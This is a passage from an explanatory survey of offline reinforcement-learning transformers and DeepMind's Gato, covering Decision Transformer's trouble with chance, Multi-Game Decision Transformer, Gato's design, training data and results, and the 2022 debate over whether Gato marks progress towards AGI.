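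More recordings do not solve the problem of luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrated this with a game of one move and three options. The safe option always pays 1. One gamble pays 1 half the time and otherwise loses enough to bring its average to −2.5. The other gamble never pays exactly 1. Decision Transformer learned from recordings of a player who chose among the three at random.

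Now ask it for a return of 1. Among the recordings that earned 1, two-thirds chose the safe option and one-third chose the gamble and won. The model copies those proportions, so its average return is

(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5) = −0.17

The losing gambles have a different return, so they don't affect what the model does when the target is 1. Even with unlimited data, the model would gamble a third of the time. An ordinary Q-learning agent averages the wins and losses of each option and takes the safe one.

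The same thing happened in a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random. Decision Transformer won 57% of games and CQL 70%. Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, won 81%. It sorts the recordings into groups that don't depend on luck, then replaces each recording's return with its group's average. This requires a good model of how the environment behaves, which may be hard to learn.

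Paster and colleagues point out that the usual tests missed this weakness because Atari games and simulated robots involve almost no chance. Many other tasks do involve chance, including conversations and any game against an unpredictable opponent.

### Multi-Game Decision Transformer: 41 games in one network

In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) tried again to learn many Atari games with one set of weights, a problem on which the joint DQN networks had failed. They chose 46 games in which DQN had clearly beaten random play, trained on 41 and held back 5. The training data were 4.1 billion steps of recorded play by DQN agents at every stage of training, from beginner to expert.

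The network divides each screen into 36 square patches, each represented by one token. A return, an action and a reward add one token each, so a step takes 39 tokens. The whole dataset contains about 160 billion tokens, and the network processes only four steps at a time.

One fixed target return would not suit 41 games, so this version predicts the return itself. After each screen, it gives a probability to every return from −20 to 100, counted in rewards of +1 and −1. The program then multiplies each probability by

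exp(10 × (R + 20) / 120)

and draws a target from the result. For example, let the network give a return of 10 a probability of 90%, a return of 40 a probability of 10%, and a return of 100 one chance in a million. After the adjustment, the probabilities are about 42%, 57% and 0.1%. The program therefore favours returns that are high but still plausible in the current game, and the network predicts an action to match.

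The largest model, with 200 million weights, averaged 126% of human level when the best and worst quarters of the games were left out. This was better than the recordings it learned from, which averaged 101% by the same measure. The model beat behaviour cloning with the same network design in 31 of the 41 games, but models each trained on a single game still scored higher overall.

The average also hides some failures. This table compares the model with a DQN-type network that learned all 41 games by trial and error:

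| Game | Multi-Game Decision Transformer | Shared DQN-type network |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 290.6 | 32.6 |
| Seaquest | 5,173.8 | 1,415.2 |
| Bank Heist | 5.0 | 1,069.6 |
| Video Pinball | 1,007.7 | 85,351.0 |

IMPALA can be compared only by its median score, which Lee and colleagues recalculated as 70% for these 41 games. Their medium-sized model, with 40 million weights, had a median of 79% over five training runs. However, its task was easier than IMPALA's because, like the student networks of 2015, it learned from agents that had already practised each game separately. Those students copied finished experts, whereas Lee and colleagues' model did better when its data also included the beginners' games.

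Scores rose steadily as the model grew from 10 million to 40 million to 200 million weights, and larger models also learned more from the same number of tokens. Researchers already knew this pattern from language models, though the evidence here covers only three sizes and a single training run of the largest. CQL did not improve with size.

For each of the five held-out games, including Pong and Space Invaders, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on 1% of that game's recordings. The fine-tuned models did better than every other pretrained method they tried, and larger models adapted better. All the pretrained methods, including CQL, beat a CQL network trained from scratch on the same data, so training on the other games did help. It is harder to tell how much it helped the transformer, because the comparison did not include a transformer trained from scratch. The five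 games also don't add to the number the original model could play, since each was played by its own fine-tuned copy.

Lee and colleagues did not show that the model could play a new game without fine-tuning, and they caution that all Atari games share one screen format and one set of actions. Their network used the GPT-2 design and a GPT-style training loss, but its vocabulary contained no words. DeepMind's Gato, published the same month, encoded text and games as the same kind of sequence.

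## 2022: Gato, one network trained on 604 tasks

Gato is a transformer with 1.18 billion weights. Reed and colleagues trained it on recordings of games and robots, together with web text and captioned images. Using the same weights for every task, it could play Atari games, caption pictures, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

### Four kinds of data in one sequence

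Gato has a separate rule for turning each kind of data into tokens:

- Text becomes word pieces from a fixed vocabulary, numbered 0 to 31,999.
- Whole numbers, such as joystick actions, keep their own values, which can run from 0 to 1,023.
- Measurements, such as a joint's angle or the force on a motor, become one of 1,024 numbers from 32,000 to 33,023.
- Images become squares of 16 by 16 pixels, in the order of print on a page: left to right, then top to bottom.

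The transformer represents each token as a list of 2,048 numbers. For text, whole numbers and measurements, the network looks up this list in a table learned during training. An image patch has no entry in the table, so a small image network computes its list from the pixels.

The first two ranges overlap. The number 3, for example, means "move right" in Atari but also stands for a word piece, so the network has to infer the meaning from context. To help with this, Gato adds a learned signal to each part of an observation to mark its position within the time step, and another signal to all actions.

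Measurements need more preparation, because one sensor may give readings near 0.01 and another readings in the hundreds. If 1,024 equal steps covered that whole range, all the small readings would fall into the same step. Reed and colleagues first compress each reading x with a formula from audio engineering called mu-law encoding:

F(x) = sgn(x) × log(100|x| + 1) / log(100 × 256 + 1)

Here sgn(x) is the sign of x, so negative readings stay negative. The program changes any value still outside −1 to 1 to the nearer limit. It then divides the range into 1,024 equal bins and adds 32,000 to the value's bin number to get the token.

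For a joint turning at a speed of 2, the formula gives log 201 / log 25,601, which is 5.30 / 10.15, or 0.522. That is 76.1% of the way from −1 to 1, so the reading falls in bin 779 and becomes token 32,779. Each bin is about 0.04 wide near a reading of 2 and about 4 wide near 200, so the rounding error is roughly the same percentage of the reading in both cases.

Motor commands already lie between −1 and 1 in all of Gato's environments, so they don't need the formula. A command of 0.3 goes straight to bin 665. When the network outputs token 32,665, the program converts it back to a command of about 0.3 and sends that to the motor.

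### How much play fits into 1,024 tokens

Each time step in a game consists of the observation, a separator token and the action. In Atari the observation is one screen and the action is one number, so the length of a step depends almost entirely on the number of image patches.

The blog post *Gato's Generalisation* assumes 20 patches per screen, but a later project suggests a higher number. In *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*, Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues (2024) describe JAT, an open model based on Gato that uses only two tokens per time step. They say its memory in Atari covers 19 times as many time steps as Gato's. If they were comparing windows with the same number of tokens, Gato used 38 tokens per step, which would fit a screen of 36 patches.

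| | 20 patches | 36 patches |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per step, with separator and action | 22 | 38 |
| Complete steps in 1,024 tokens | 46 | 26 |
| Playing time at 15 actions per second | 3.1 seconds | 1.7 seconds |

Either figure is well above the four frames that DQN received. But a two-minute game at this rate has 1,800 steps, or at least 39,600 tokens, so a whole game could never fit in Gato's context window.

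Robots use up the window even faster, because they have cameras as well as many joints. *RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023) describes a DeepMind robot agent with Gato's architecture and the same limit of 1,024 tokens, which the paper estimates covers about three time steps.

### Learning only the words and the actions

Gato's training goal is the language-model loss with a switch added for each token:

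L = −Σ m_l × log p(s_l | s₁, …, s_l₋₁)

The sum runs over all the tokens s_l in a sequence. The switch m_l is 1 if the token is text or a recorded action, and 0 otherwise. If the player in a recording moved right and the network gave that action a probability of 0.25, the step adds −log 0.25, or 1.39, to the loss. The screen and the separator add nothing, although the network uses them to predict the action. The patches of a captioned photograph also add nothing, while every word of the caption adds to the loss.

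Unlike the Trajectory Transformer, Gato therefore doesn't learn to predict what the game will show next. Reed and colleagues didn't test whether predicting observations would have helped, but two later teams did so with their own models. Gallouédec and colleagues trained JAT on six tasks, varying how much of the total loss came from predicting observations. JAT reached 94.5% of the expert score when it didn't predict observations, and 99.1% when they made up 0.5% of the loss. When they made up half, the extra goal seemed to interfere with learning to act. Bousmalis and colleagues also got better results when RoboCat predicted images as well as actions. They had it predict images five time steps ahead because consecutive images can look almost the same.

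### Naming the task by showing it

A network that plays both Pong and Breakout can identify the game from the screen. This doesn't work for Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks such as opening drawers and pressing buttons, because every task uses the same robot arm and the same format for observations and actions. Earlier systems used a label for each game or a command token to specify the task, while Gato receives part of a demonstration.

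In training, a quarter of the sequences began with an extract from another episode of the same task, recorded from the same player. Half of these extracts came from the end of the episode and often showed the finished result, such as an open drawer. The other half came from random points. When Reed and colleagues tested Gato on control tasks, they normally began with an extract from a successful demonstration.

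JAT receives no such prompt. It reached 62.8% of the expert score on Meta-World, compared with Gato's 87.0%, and failed to learn some tasks at all, including one called basketball. Gallouédec and colleagues suspect that the network could not always identify the task. The two models also differ in size and training data, so the gap is only weak evidence that prompting helps.

To play a game, the program starts the sequence with the tokens of the demonstration, then adds those of the opening screen. The network then produces the action as a language model produces text. If the action has several parts, such as commands for six motors, the network produces them one at a time, and each can depend on the ones before it. According to Reed and colleagues, the program then decodes the tokens into an action, the environment responds with a new observation, and the program adds the observation to the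 sequence. Once the window is full, the oldest tokens drop out. To write text, the program runs the same loop without an environment.

### What counts as a task

Of the 604 tasks, 596 are control tasks drawn from 16 collections. The other eight are datasets of text or of images with text. Control data made up 85.3% of training and the eight datasets made up 14.7%, including 6.7% for plain text.

| Source | Tasks | Share of training |
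|---|---|---|
| DM Lab: first-person 3D worlds | 254 | 9.4% |
| DM Control Suite: simulated bodies, in four versions | 110 | 17.8% |
| Atari, in two sets | 79 | 19.5% |
| BabyAI: a grid world with written instructions | 46 | 9.1% |
| Meta-World: a simulated robot arm | 45 | 9.0% |
| Seven other control collections | 62 | 20.6% |
| Plain text | 1 | 6.7% |
| Images with text | 7 | 8.0% |

The number 604 is a poor measure of Gato's range because the tasks differ so much in size. More than 40% are levels in a single 3D world. Many of the 110 Control Suite tasks repeat another task with camera images instead of sensor readings, or with a slightly altered body. A huge collection of web pages, books, news and code, however, counts as one task. Counting kinds of activity would give a much lower number, though still higher than for any earlier network that played games.

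Gato was trained for a million updates, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 524 billion tokens in four days. Most of these tokens came from play, and roughly 35 billion, or 6.7%, came from plain text. Text had more influence than this share suggests, because nearly every token in a page of text counts towards the loss, while in a window of Atari play only the few dozen actions do.

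Nearly all of that play came from specialist agents. For each Atari game, Reed and colleagues first trained a separate reinforcement-learning agent for 200 million steps and recorded some of its games. The DM Lab data came from an IMPALA agent, and the BabyAI data from a hand-written program. Like the much smaller student networks of 2015, Gato copied one expert per game.

Recordings made while an agent is still learning include a lot of bad play. Gato has no return-to-go labels to tell it apart from good play, so the team removed the bad episodes instead. They defined the expert return for a task as the best average that the specialist kept up over a long run of episodes:

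expert return = max over j of (R_j + R_j₊₁ + … + R_j₊W₋₁) / W

Gato's training data was filtered to keep episodes whose total reward was at least 80% of the agent's best average over a run of consecutive episodes. The length of the run was a tenth of all the agent's episodes or 1,000, whichever was smaller. For example, if an agent recorded 5,000 games and its best run of 500 averaged 200 points, Gato would train only on games that scored 160 or more.

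### Scores on the training tasks

Reed and colleagues ran Gato 50 times on each simulated task and scaled its average score so that random play is 0% and the specialist is 100%. They report that it scored above 50% on more than 450 of 604 tasks. The denominator should be the 596 control tasks, because the other eight are text and image datasets with no specialist score. This changes the share for 450 tasks from 74.5% to 75.5%.

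Gato met the test's threshold on 450 tasks, but that threshold was half the expert's score, and the experts were mostly other programs. ActuIA's *Focus on Gato, DeepMind's general purpose agent* overstated this result when it said Gato would be better than human experts at those tasks.

The averages vary widely from one collection to another:

| Collection | Gato's average, as a share of the expert score |
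|---|---|
| BabyAI | 93.2% |
| Meta-World | 87.0% |
| DM Control Suite | 63.6% |
| Atari | 30.9% |

Some of these numbers are misleadingly high or low because they depend on how good the expert is. A specialist can score many times as much as a human at an Atari game, so 30.9% of its score may still be good play. Gato matched or beat the average human in 23 of the 51 standard Atari games, and scored more than twice the human's score in 11.

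The paper reports that Gato scored 75% on BossLevel, which it describes as the hardest level in BabyAI. Two earlier systems trained on that level alone, with a million demonstrations, had scored 77% and 90%. *Gato’s Generalisation* objects that, according to a footnote in the Gato paper, Gato did worse on some other levels.

Reed and colleagues trained a second network, of the same design and size as Gato, on only the 51 Atari games. It beat the average human in 44 of them, while Gato did so in 23. It fell short only in the seven games where the specialists that produced its training recordings were also below the human average.

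So the recordings contained enough information for 44 games, and a network of 1.18 billion weights was large enough to learn them. Gato fell short because it also had to learn other tasks. Those tasks may have interfered with the games, the network may have been too small to learn them all, or it may have been trained too little on Atari, which made up only about a fifth of its training. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, but Reed and colleagues favour capacity and suggest that a larger Gato would do better.

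A small network gave a similar result on Meta-World. It had 79 million weights, was trained only on the 50 Meta-World tasks, and succeeded 96.6% of the time.

JAT later matched Gato's Atari average, at 31.1%, with less than a sixth of the weights. Gallouédec and colleagues urge great caution about this comparison because they had to use their own experts to set the scale. The result still suggests that a network of Gato's size could score higher on Atari.

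### A real robot, and weak conversation

The robot task is to pick up a red object and stack it on a blue one while ignoring a green one. The objects have odd shapes, and some roll or slide. On shapes that had not appeared in training, Gato succeeded 50% of the time and an earlier specialist 49%. For the version of the test that allows training on the same shapes, Bousmalis and colleagues report that Gato averaged 78% over five sets of objects and the specialist 79%. Gato's results ranged from 58% on one set to 96% on two others.

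Here, unlike in Atari, Gato did as well as a network built for the task, even though it had also learned hundreds of others. Reed and colleagues limited Gato to 1.18 billion weights so that it could choose actions fast enough to control the robot arm in real time.

For text, the paper gives examples but no scores on language tests. It prints captions for the first few pictures in a held-out set, without selecting the best, and some dialogues that the team picked by hand. Gato's replies are usually on topic but often shallow or wrong. AI Business' *DeepMind's Gato* reports that, when asked for the capital of France, Gato answered "Marseille" on one occasion and "Paris" on another.

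Gato's weak conversation is unsurprising, given that it had 1.18 billion weights and trained on 35 billion tokens of text. GPT-3, released two years earlier, had 148 times as many weights and trained only on text. JAT, which is smaller than Gato, was even weaker and completed "My favorite book is" with "a book by the author of the book".

### Three sizes

To see whether a bigger network would help, Reed and colleagues trained versions with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion weights on the same mixture of data. They scored each version by averaging its share of the expert score within each collection of tasks, then averaging across collections, so that the 254 DM Lab tasks would not dominate the result. After the same number of training tokens, the larger networks performed clearly better.

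Language models and the Multi-Game Decision Transformer had shown the same pattern. Gato extended it to a mixture of text, games and robots, but three sizes are too few to predict how much a network ten times larger would gain. The measure also covers only tasks in the training data, so it shows that larger networks copied their teachers better, but not whether they were better at new tasks.

### Four tasks held back

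Reed and colleagues tested this by removing four tasks from the training data altogether:

- swinging up a pole attached to a cart, from the DM Control Suite
- an assembly task for the Meta-World robot arm
- finding apples in a DM Lab world
- the Atari game Boxing

The researchers then fine-tuned Gato on a limited number of demonstrations of each new task and measured its performance. If training on hundreds of other tasks teaches something general, Gato should need fewer demonstrations to learn a new one than a network trained from scratch.

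The team compared four starting points to find out which part of the earlier training mattered. One network had trained on all the data, one only on data from the same collection as the new task, one only on text and images, and one started from random weights. They used the version with 364 million weights because each comparison needed new networks.

| New task | All data | Same collection only | Text and images only |
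|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | Best | Second best | No benefit |
| Assembly | Best, by a small margin | Second best | Worse than random weights |
| Apples | No better than same collection | Close to the maximum score | Some benefit |
| Boxing | Worse than random weights | Worse than random weights | Worse than random weights |

The first two rows contain the best evidence for broad transfer. A network trained on text, photographs, Atari, 3D worlds and simulated bodies learned the cart-and-pole task better than one trained only on simulated bodies. But training on text and images alone did not help, and it hurt performance on the assembly task. Neither task uses a camera, so the network could not apply what it had learned from pictures. The extra benefit more likely came from the other control data, though the experiment did not include a network trained on all the control data without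 the text.

Training on text and images did help in the apple task, where the agent sees through a camera. Reed and colleagues suggest that DM Lab scenes look enough like photographs that learning to caption images helps with the task.

By contrast, even a network that had trained on the other Atari games learned Boxing less well than one that started with random weights. The team attributes this to Boxing looking very different from everything else in the data. Parisotto and colleagues' student network had the same difficulty with Robotank.

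*Gato's Generalisation* draws a rule from these results: fine-tuning is fast after training on closely related tasks, slow without it, and worse after training on distracting ones. That fits the table fairly well, but it doesn't explain why training on all the data worked better than training on the same collection alone for the first two tasks. The post argues more convincingly that four tasks, only one of them an Atari game, are too few to establish a general ability. The scoring method also adds some uncertainty, because the team tested each network every 100 training steps, smoothed the scores and reported the highest, which favours networks whose scores fluctuate.

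### Stacking blue on green

Gato's earlier training helped most on the real robot. In all of its robot data, the red object went on the blue one. Reed and colleagues changed the task to stacking blue on green and had people guide the arm through it 500 times, recording 2 hours and 45 minutes in total. They then fine-tuned Gato on these recordings and a small share of simulated demonstrations of the same task.

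Gato then succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts, or 0.5%. It usually moved towards the blue object and sometimes placed it on the green one, but the stack almost never stayed up, apparently because the network lacked precision.

Gato had already learned that precision from training to stack red blocks on blue ones with the same arm. Reusing it is useful because few people would want to record thousands of demonstrations for every small change to a job. But the two tasks are very similar, and the team did not fine-tune a network trained only on robot data for comparison, so the result doesn't show that training on Atari or web text helped.

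Bousmalis and colleagues trained one version of RoboCat only on building structures with robot arms, mostly in simulation, and left out blue-on-green stacking. This version always failed at the task on the real robot before fine-tuning, but succeeded 88% of the time after fine-tuning on the same 500 demonstrations. RoboCat also encodes images differently from Gato and receives a picture of the goal, which may explain part of the difference in results. Still, for this task, a narrower set of closely related data prepared the model at least as well as Gato's much broader one.

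When the new task was closer still, Gato needed very little data. Reed and colleagues fine-tuned it to stack a red object on a blue one with unfamiliar shapes, using demonstrations from an expert program. Gato matched the expert with ten demonstrations and did slightly better with 100 to 1,000.

### What copying could not provide

A model trained to imitate a teacher can outperform it in limited ways, by making fewer mistakes or by training only on the teacher's better episodes. But Gato, like other agents trained only on recordings, could not find better strategies by trying them out.

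Gallouédec and colleagues report an extreme example of this limit in JAT's training data. Their expert scored about 3,700 in the Atari game Asterix, while a leading reinforcement-learning agent had scored more than 999,000.

RoboCat reduced the need for human demonstrations, though each new task still began with 100 to 1,000 of them. Bousmalis and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the model on new tasks, let the copies practise on real robots, and added the recordings to the training data for the next version. Separate networks judged from the camera images whether each attempt had succeeded. The next version could learn from far more attempts than people had demonstrated.

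Unlike GPT-3, which could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, Gato also could not learn one from the prompt alone. Reed and colleagues had hoped that a demonstration would be enough, but one demonstration was far longer than the 1,024-token window, and their hardware did not have enough memory for a window long enough to be useful. The extract in the prompt only had to indicate which task to perform when Gato had already learned it, but would have had to show how to perform an unfamiliar one.

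Gato therefore needed fine-tuning for every new skill. Bousmalis and colleagues note that fine-tuning their own system may make it worse at its original tasks. The Gato that stacked blue on green was a separate copy, and nobody tested whether it could still play Atari.

In 2025, *Making Universal Policies Universal* still described Gato as the policy trained on the most diverse set of decision tasks. It also called the heavy computation needed to train such policies from scratch a bottleneck, and noted that researchers had begun to build on models already trained on text and images. Gato had instead started from random weights and learned language and games together.

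## 2022–2023: the dispute over what Gato showed about general intelligence

DeepMind published Gato on May 12, 2022, and within days researchers, journalists and forum writers were arguing about whether it was a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term has no agreed meaning, but it usually refers to AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. The dispute was more about what Gato still lacked than about its scores, and the two sides often meant different things by "general".

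### Scale, or something missing

Nando de Freitas, one of the senior researchers on the Gato paper, gave the optimistic view on Twitter on May 14. The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI* reprints his thread, which opens: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" By scale, de Freitas meant not only larger networks but also safer models, more efficient computing, faster output, better memory, and more kinds and new sources of data. He wrote that solving these problems is what will deliver AGI. He dismissed philosophical debate about symbols, arguing that large networks can create and manipulate symbols by themselves. On this view, Gato's short memory and weak conversation were familiar engineering problems.

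Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, replied in the first post of a new newsletter. Marcus called the position "Scaling-Uber-Alles" and granted that it was a legitimate hypothesis, but objected that ever larger models kept making errors no person would make. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, could draw an astronaut on a horse but had trouble with "a red cube on top of a blue cube". Marcus saw the same mixture of brilliance and incomprehension in Gato, and argued that critics had described such failures since 1988. More data has helped with some problems, but that doesn't guarantee it will work for all of them.

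Gato could stack a red object on a blue one with a real robot arm, which was new for a network that also wrote text. But it had learned this from many demonstrations, and the result doesn't show that Gato understood "on top of" in a sentence about objects it had never handled. De Freitas was counting the kinds of task one network could perform, while Marcus wanted evidence of understanding that extended beyond those tasks.

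Marcus quotes a researcher at DeepMind itself, Murray Shanahan, who saw very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone would lead to human-level generalisation. According to The Decoder's *General AI through scaling*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought scaling was necessary but that some basic concepts were still missing.

Some participants put numbers on their disagreement. *Gary Marcus*, a collection of writing by the blogger Scott Alexander, records that Marcus gave a 10% chance of reaching full AGI without a paradigm shift, while Alexander gave 40%. Marcus gave a 20% chance of reaching it without some kind of explicit symbol manipulation, and Alexander gave 66%. In June, Marcus offered to bet against Elon Musk's suggestion that AGI might arrive before 2029, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 6/14/22* (2022). Marcus later wrote in *What game over for the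 latest paradigm* that de Freitas had never replied.

### Six hundred specialists in one box

In a LessWrong thread about Reed and colleagues' Gato paper, one commenter drew the practical lesson that anyone who can build specialists for hundreds or thousands of tasks can now make a single agent that does them all, by turning recordings of the specialists into tokens and training a transformer on them. A reply added that the combined network can also be fine-tuned for a new task, then compressed into a small specialist once the task is common enough to justify the effort. Some in the thread were willing to call Gato "sub-human-level AGI", and others preferred "proto-AGI".

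Critics accepted that Gato combined many skills in one network but denied that this made it general. The Next Web compared it to a games console that can store 600 games, and called it a bundle of narrow, pre-trained models. *Gato's Generalisation* considers Gato no more general than the collection of experts it learned from. The post treats Gato as a case of distillation, like the Atari student networks of 2015, and questions whether the distillation was efficient. The 2015 version of DQN used little more than a million weights per game and a quarter of the practice that Gato's Atari teachers had. Separate DQN networks for all 51 standard games would together have well under a tenth of Gato's 1.18 billion weights. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Gato's weights also had to serve hundreds of other tasks and its teachers played better than DQN.

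The console comparison fits Atari, where each game had its own teacher, but not the 254 DM Lab levels. Reed and colleagues recorded all of those levels with one IMPALA agent, which had trained on only 18 tasks and was not trained further before the recording. For these levels, Gato copied a network that already had some breadth. That makes "600 narrow models" a poor description, but it also means part of Gato's breadth came from its teacher.

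Tasks that share weights can affect one another, unlike games on a console. *Gato's Generalisation* speculates that Gato's network recognises which family of tasks it is in from the format of the tokens, then handles each family more or less separately. To test this, the post proposes training a very small classifier to name the current task from the activity in Gato's early layers. If the classifier succeeded easily, and particular parts of the later layers served only particular tasks, Gato would look more like a console. If the same parts served many tasks, the comparison with a console would fail.

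### How forecasts moved

Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, had a question about when a "weakly general" AI would appear. According to New Savanna's *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), this meant a single system that could pass a kind of Turing test, do well on the SAT (an American university entrance exam) and play video games, among other things. Gato was relevant because it was a single system that both wrote text and played games.

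Forecasts of when AGI would arrive were already changing before Gato. According to *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022), the Metaculus community's predicted date had fallen to 2036 by April 12. Commenters wondered whether PaLM, a large language model from Google, had caused the drop. One noted that the predicted date had been even earlier, 2032, in November 2020. The commenter also noted that about 60 new forecasters had joined within a few days, an increase of about 20%. New forecasters can shift the median without anyone changing their mind. If 60 newcomers join 300 forecasters and all give earlier dates than the existing group, the new median is the old 40th percentile, assuming each forecast counts equally.

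| Date of forecast | What the forecast was for | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | AGI, Metaculus community | 2032 |
| April 12, 2022 | AGI, Metaculus community | 2036 |
| April 19, 2022 | Weakly general AI | 2033 |
| July 1, 2022 | First AGI, top forecasters only | June 2030 |
| October 31, 2022 | Weakly general AI | 2028 |

The July figure comes from a Metaculus question by Tamay (2020), *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first…*, which asked two years in advance what date the site's best forecasters would give for AGI. The community had expected May 2035, but the top forecasters' date was five years earlier. The October figure appears in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis of a forecasting tournament. New Savanna later updated the date in its headline from 2033 to 2029.

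In the comments on a post by Jotto999 (2022), *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, the forecaster David Johnston explained moving from a prediction of 2034, made when the community was at 2042, to 2026 after Gato. Johnston's main doubt had been whether anyone would bother to combine "wordy things" and game playing in one system. If nobody did, the question might stay open long after the separate abilities existed. Gato removed that doubt, which is a sensible reason to change a forecast about a question with those particular requirements, but much weaker evidence about when a machine will match human intelligence.

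Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter on Jotto999's post, thought it was right to criticise Metaculus for "updating so hard on Gato", because Gato combined components that researchers had already published and the forecasts should have moved earlier. A comment on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* supports the view that Gato was only one influence on the forecasts. Predicted dates had moved later throughout 2021 and appear to have started moving earlier around December, months before Gato, PaLM or DALL-E 2.

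A separate Metaculus question had stricter requirements. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* says the system must pass a Turing test in which the judge tries to expose it, show expertise in many fields, and do physical work such as assembling a car from instructions. The community's forecast for this version moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. The forecast dates for the two questions had been more than 20 years apart, although people casually called both forecasts of AGI.

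### Definitions with numbers in them

Counting tasks doesn't settle what "general" means. O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?* asks whether a machine would need to perform thousands or millions of tasks to qualify, and whether anyone could list them. Several researchers have tried to define general intelligence in other ways, and their definitions lead to different conclusions about Gato.

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed the most abstract measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

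Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. By this measure, an intelligent agent earns a high reward across all these environments, with more weight on simple ones. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

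Nobody can calculate this score, because no general method finds the shortest program, but Gato's performance can be roughly estimated. Many Atari cartridges held 4 kilobytes, or 32,768 bits, and a simulation must also include the console. Unless that code compresses enormously, each game's weight is close to zero, so skill at all 51 games would hardly affect the total. The score would depend instead on the ability to work out simple, unfamiliar environments from their rewards. Gato's input contains no rewards, so a modest trial-and-error learner might well score higher. A weakness of the measure is that K depends on the programming language. In a language with a built-in Atari emulator, Atari games would have much shorter programs and count for more.

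François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) puts the emphasis on speed of learning. In simplified form, Chollet's measure is

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is high when the test situations differ a lot from the training situations. Priors are what was built into the system, and experience is what it used to learn. Two systems with the same skill can therefore get very different scores. A large training set counts against a system that merely repeats what was in it, but not against one that uses it to learn very different tasks quickly.

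Gato would score low on Chollet's measure. Its hundreds of training tasks would add little, because it had seen recordings of every one, so the generalisation difficulty was low and the experience very large. Its best result by this measure is the blue-on-green stacking test, but the new task was close to the old one, and Gato's experience must include the 524 billion tokens of earlier training as well as the 500 demonstrations. On Boxing, that earlier training made learning worse. Chollet's later benchmarks follow the same principle, including ARC-AGI-3, which consists of unfamiliar games.

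*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and colleagues at DeepMind, replaces the single number with a grid that rates systems by performance and classes them as narrow or general. A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Required performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
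| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans |

Morris and colleagues placed AlphaZero at level 5 in the narrow column and the 2023 version of ChatGPT at level 1 in the general one. Gato is harder to place. It beat the average human in 23 of 51 Atari games, performing far above level 1 in some and below it in others, and they don't count robot skills towards generality. Its conversation was weak, and it needed fine-tuning to learn a new skill. It probably fits best in the narrow column, as an uneven performer on an unusually long list of tasks, though someone who counts fine-tuning as learning could argue for the bottom of the general column.

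*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares a system with a well-educated adult. It scores ten areas from a psychological theory of human abilities, each worth 10% of the total: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. GPT-4 scored 27%. Marcus, the critic of 2022, co-wrote the paper.

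The paper doesn't score Gato, but Gato would almost certainly score well below GPT-4, even though GPT-4 couldn't control a robot arm in real time. Gato had no sound input and couldn't store anything new after training, so it would earn no points in two areas. Its context window covered only a few seconds of Atari, and it sometimes got the capital of France wrong. The definition deliberately leaves out motor skills, so most of what was new about Gato would earn no points either. This makes the definition a poor measure for robotics, but useful for correcting the idea that a model that can do 604 tasks must be able to do almost everything.

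None of these definitions makes Gato a general intelligence in the human sense, but Gato partly meets them, so "proto-AGI" and "not AGI" can both be defended. One commenter in the thread about Reed and colleagues' paper suggested a continuous score that would rise with the variety and complexity of the tasks, how well the system solves them, and how little directly relevant experience it needs. Of these, Gato is strong only in the range of its tasks.

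### Does copying rule out intelligence?

Critics often objected that Gato only mimics. In the thread about Reed and colleagues' paper, one commenter pointed out that Gato cannot simulate the results of several possible actions and use them to improve. The commenter expected a larger Gato to keep getting better, but only with more demonstrations, and argued that most of the intelligence would then be in the demonstrations. The commenter also expected systems that experiment and plan to eventually improve faster.

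A good reply in the same thread was that a system with fixed weights can still learn while it runs. GPT-3 also learned only by copying, yet it could pick up a new text task from a few examples in its prompt. Predicting many varied documents had apparently taught it to use patterns in its input. A network that copies enough varied play might learn to adapt in a similar way.

Imitating a program can also require more than storing a copy of it. Reed and colleagues explain that in BabyAI, the program that produced the demonstrations had extra information about the grid world. Gato did not have that information, so a stored copy of the program would not have worked in its place. Gato still reached 93.2% of the program's score.

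GPT-3 is a counterexample to the simple objection that a system trained by imitation can't be general. But the comparison supports only the possibility that Gato was general, because Gato never showed the same ability. The objection is stronger when it is about how well Gato played, since Gato could not search for better strategies than its teachers'.

### The missing transfer on Atari

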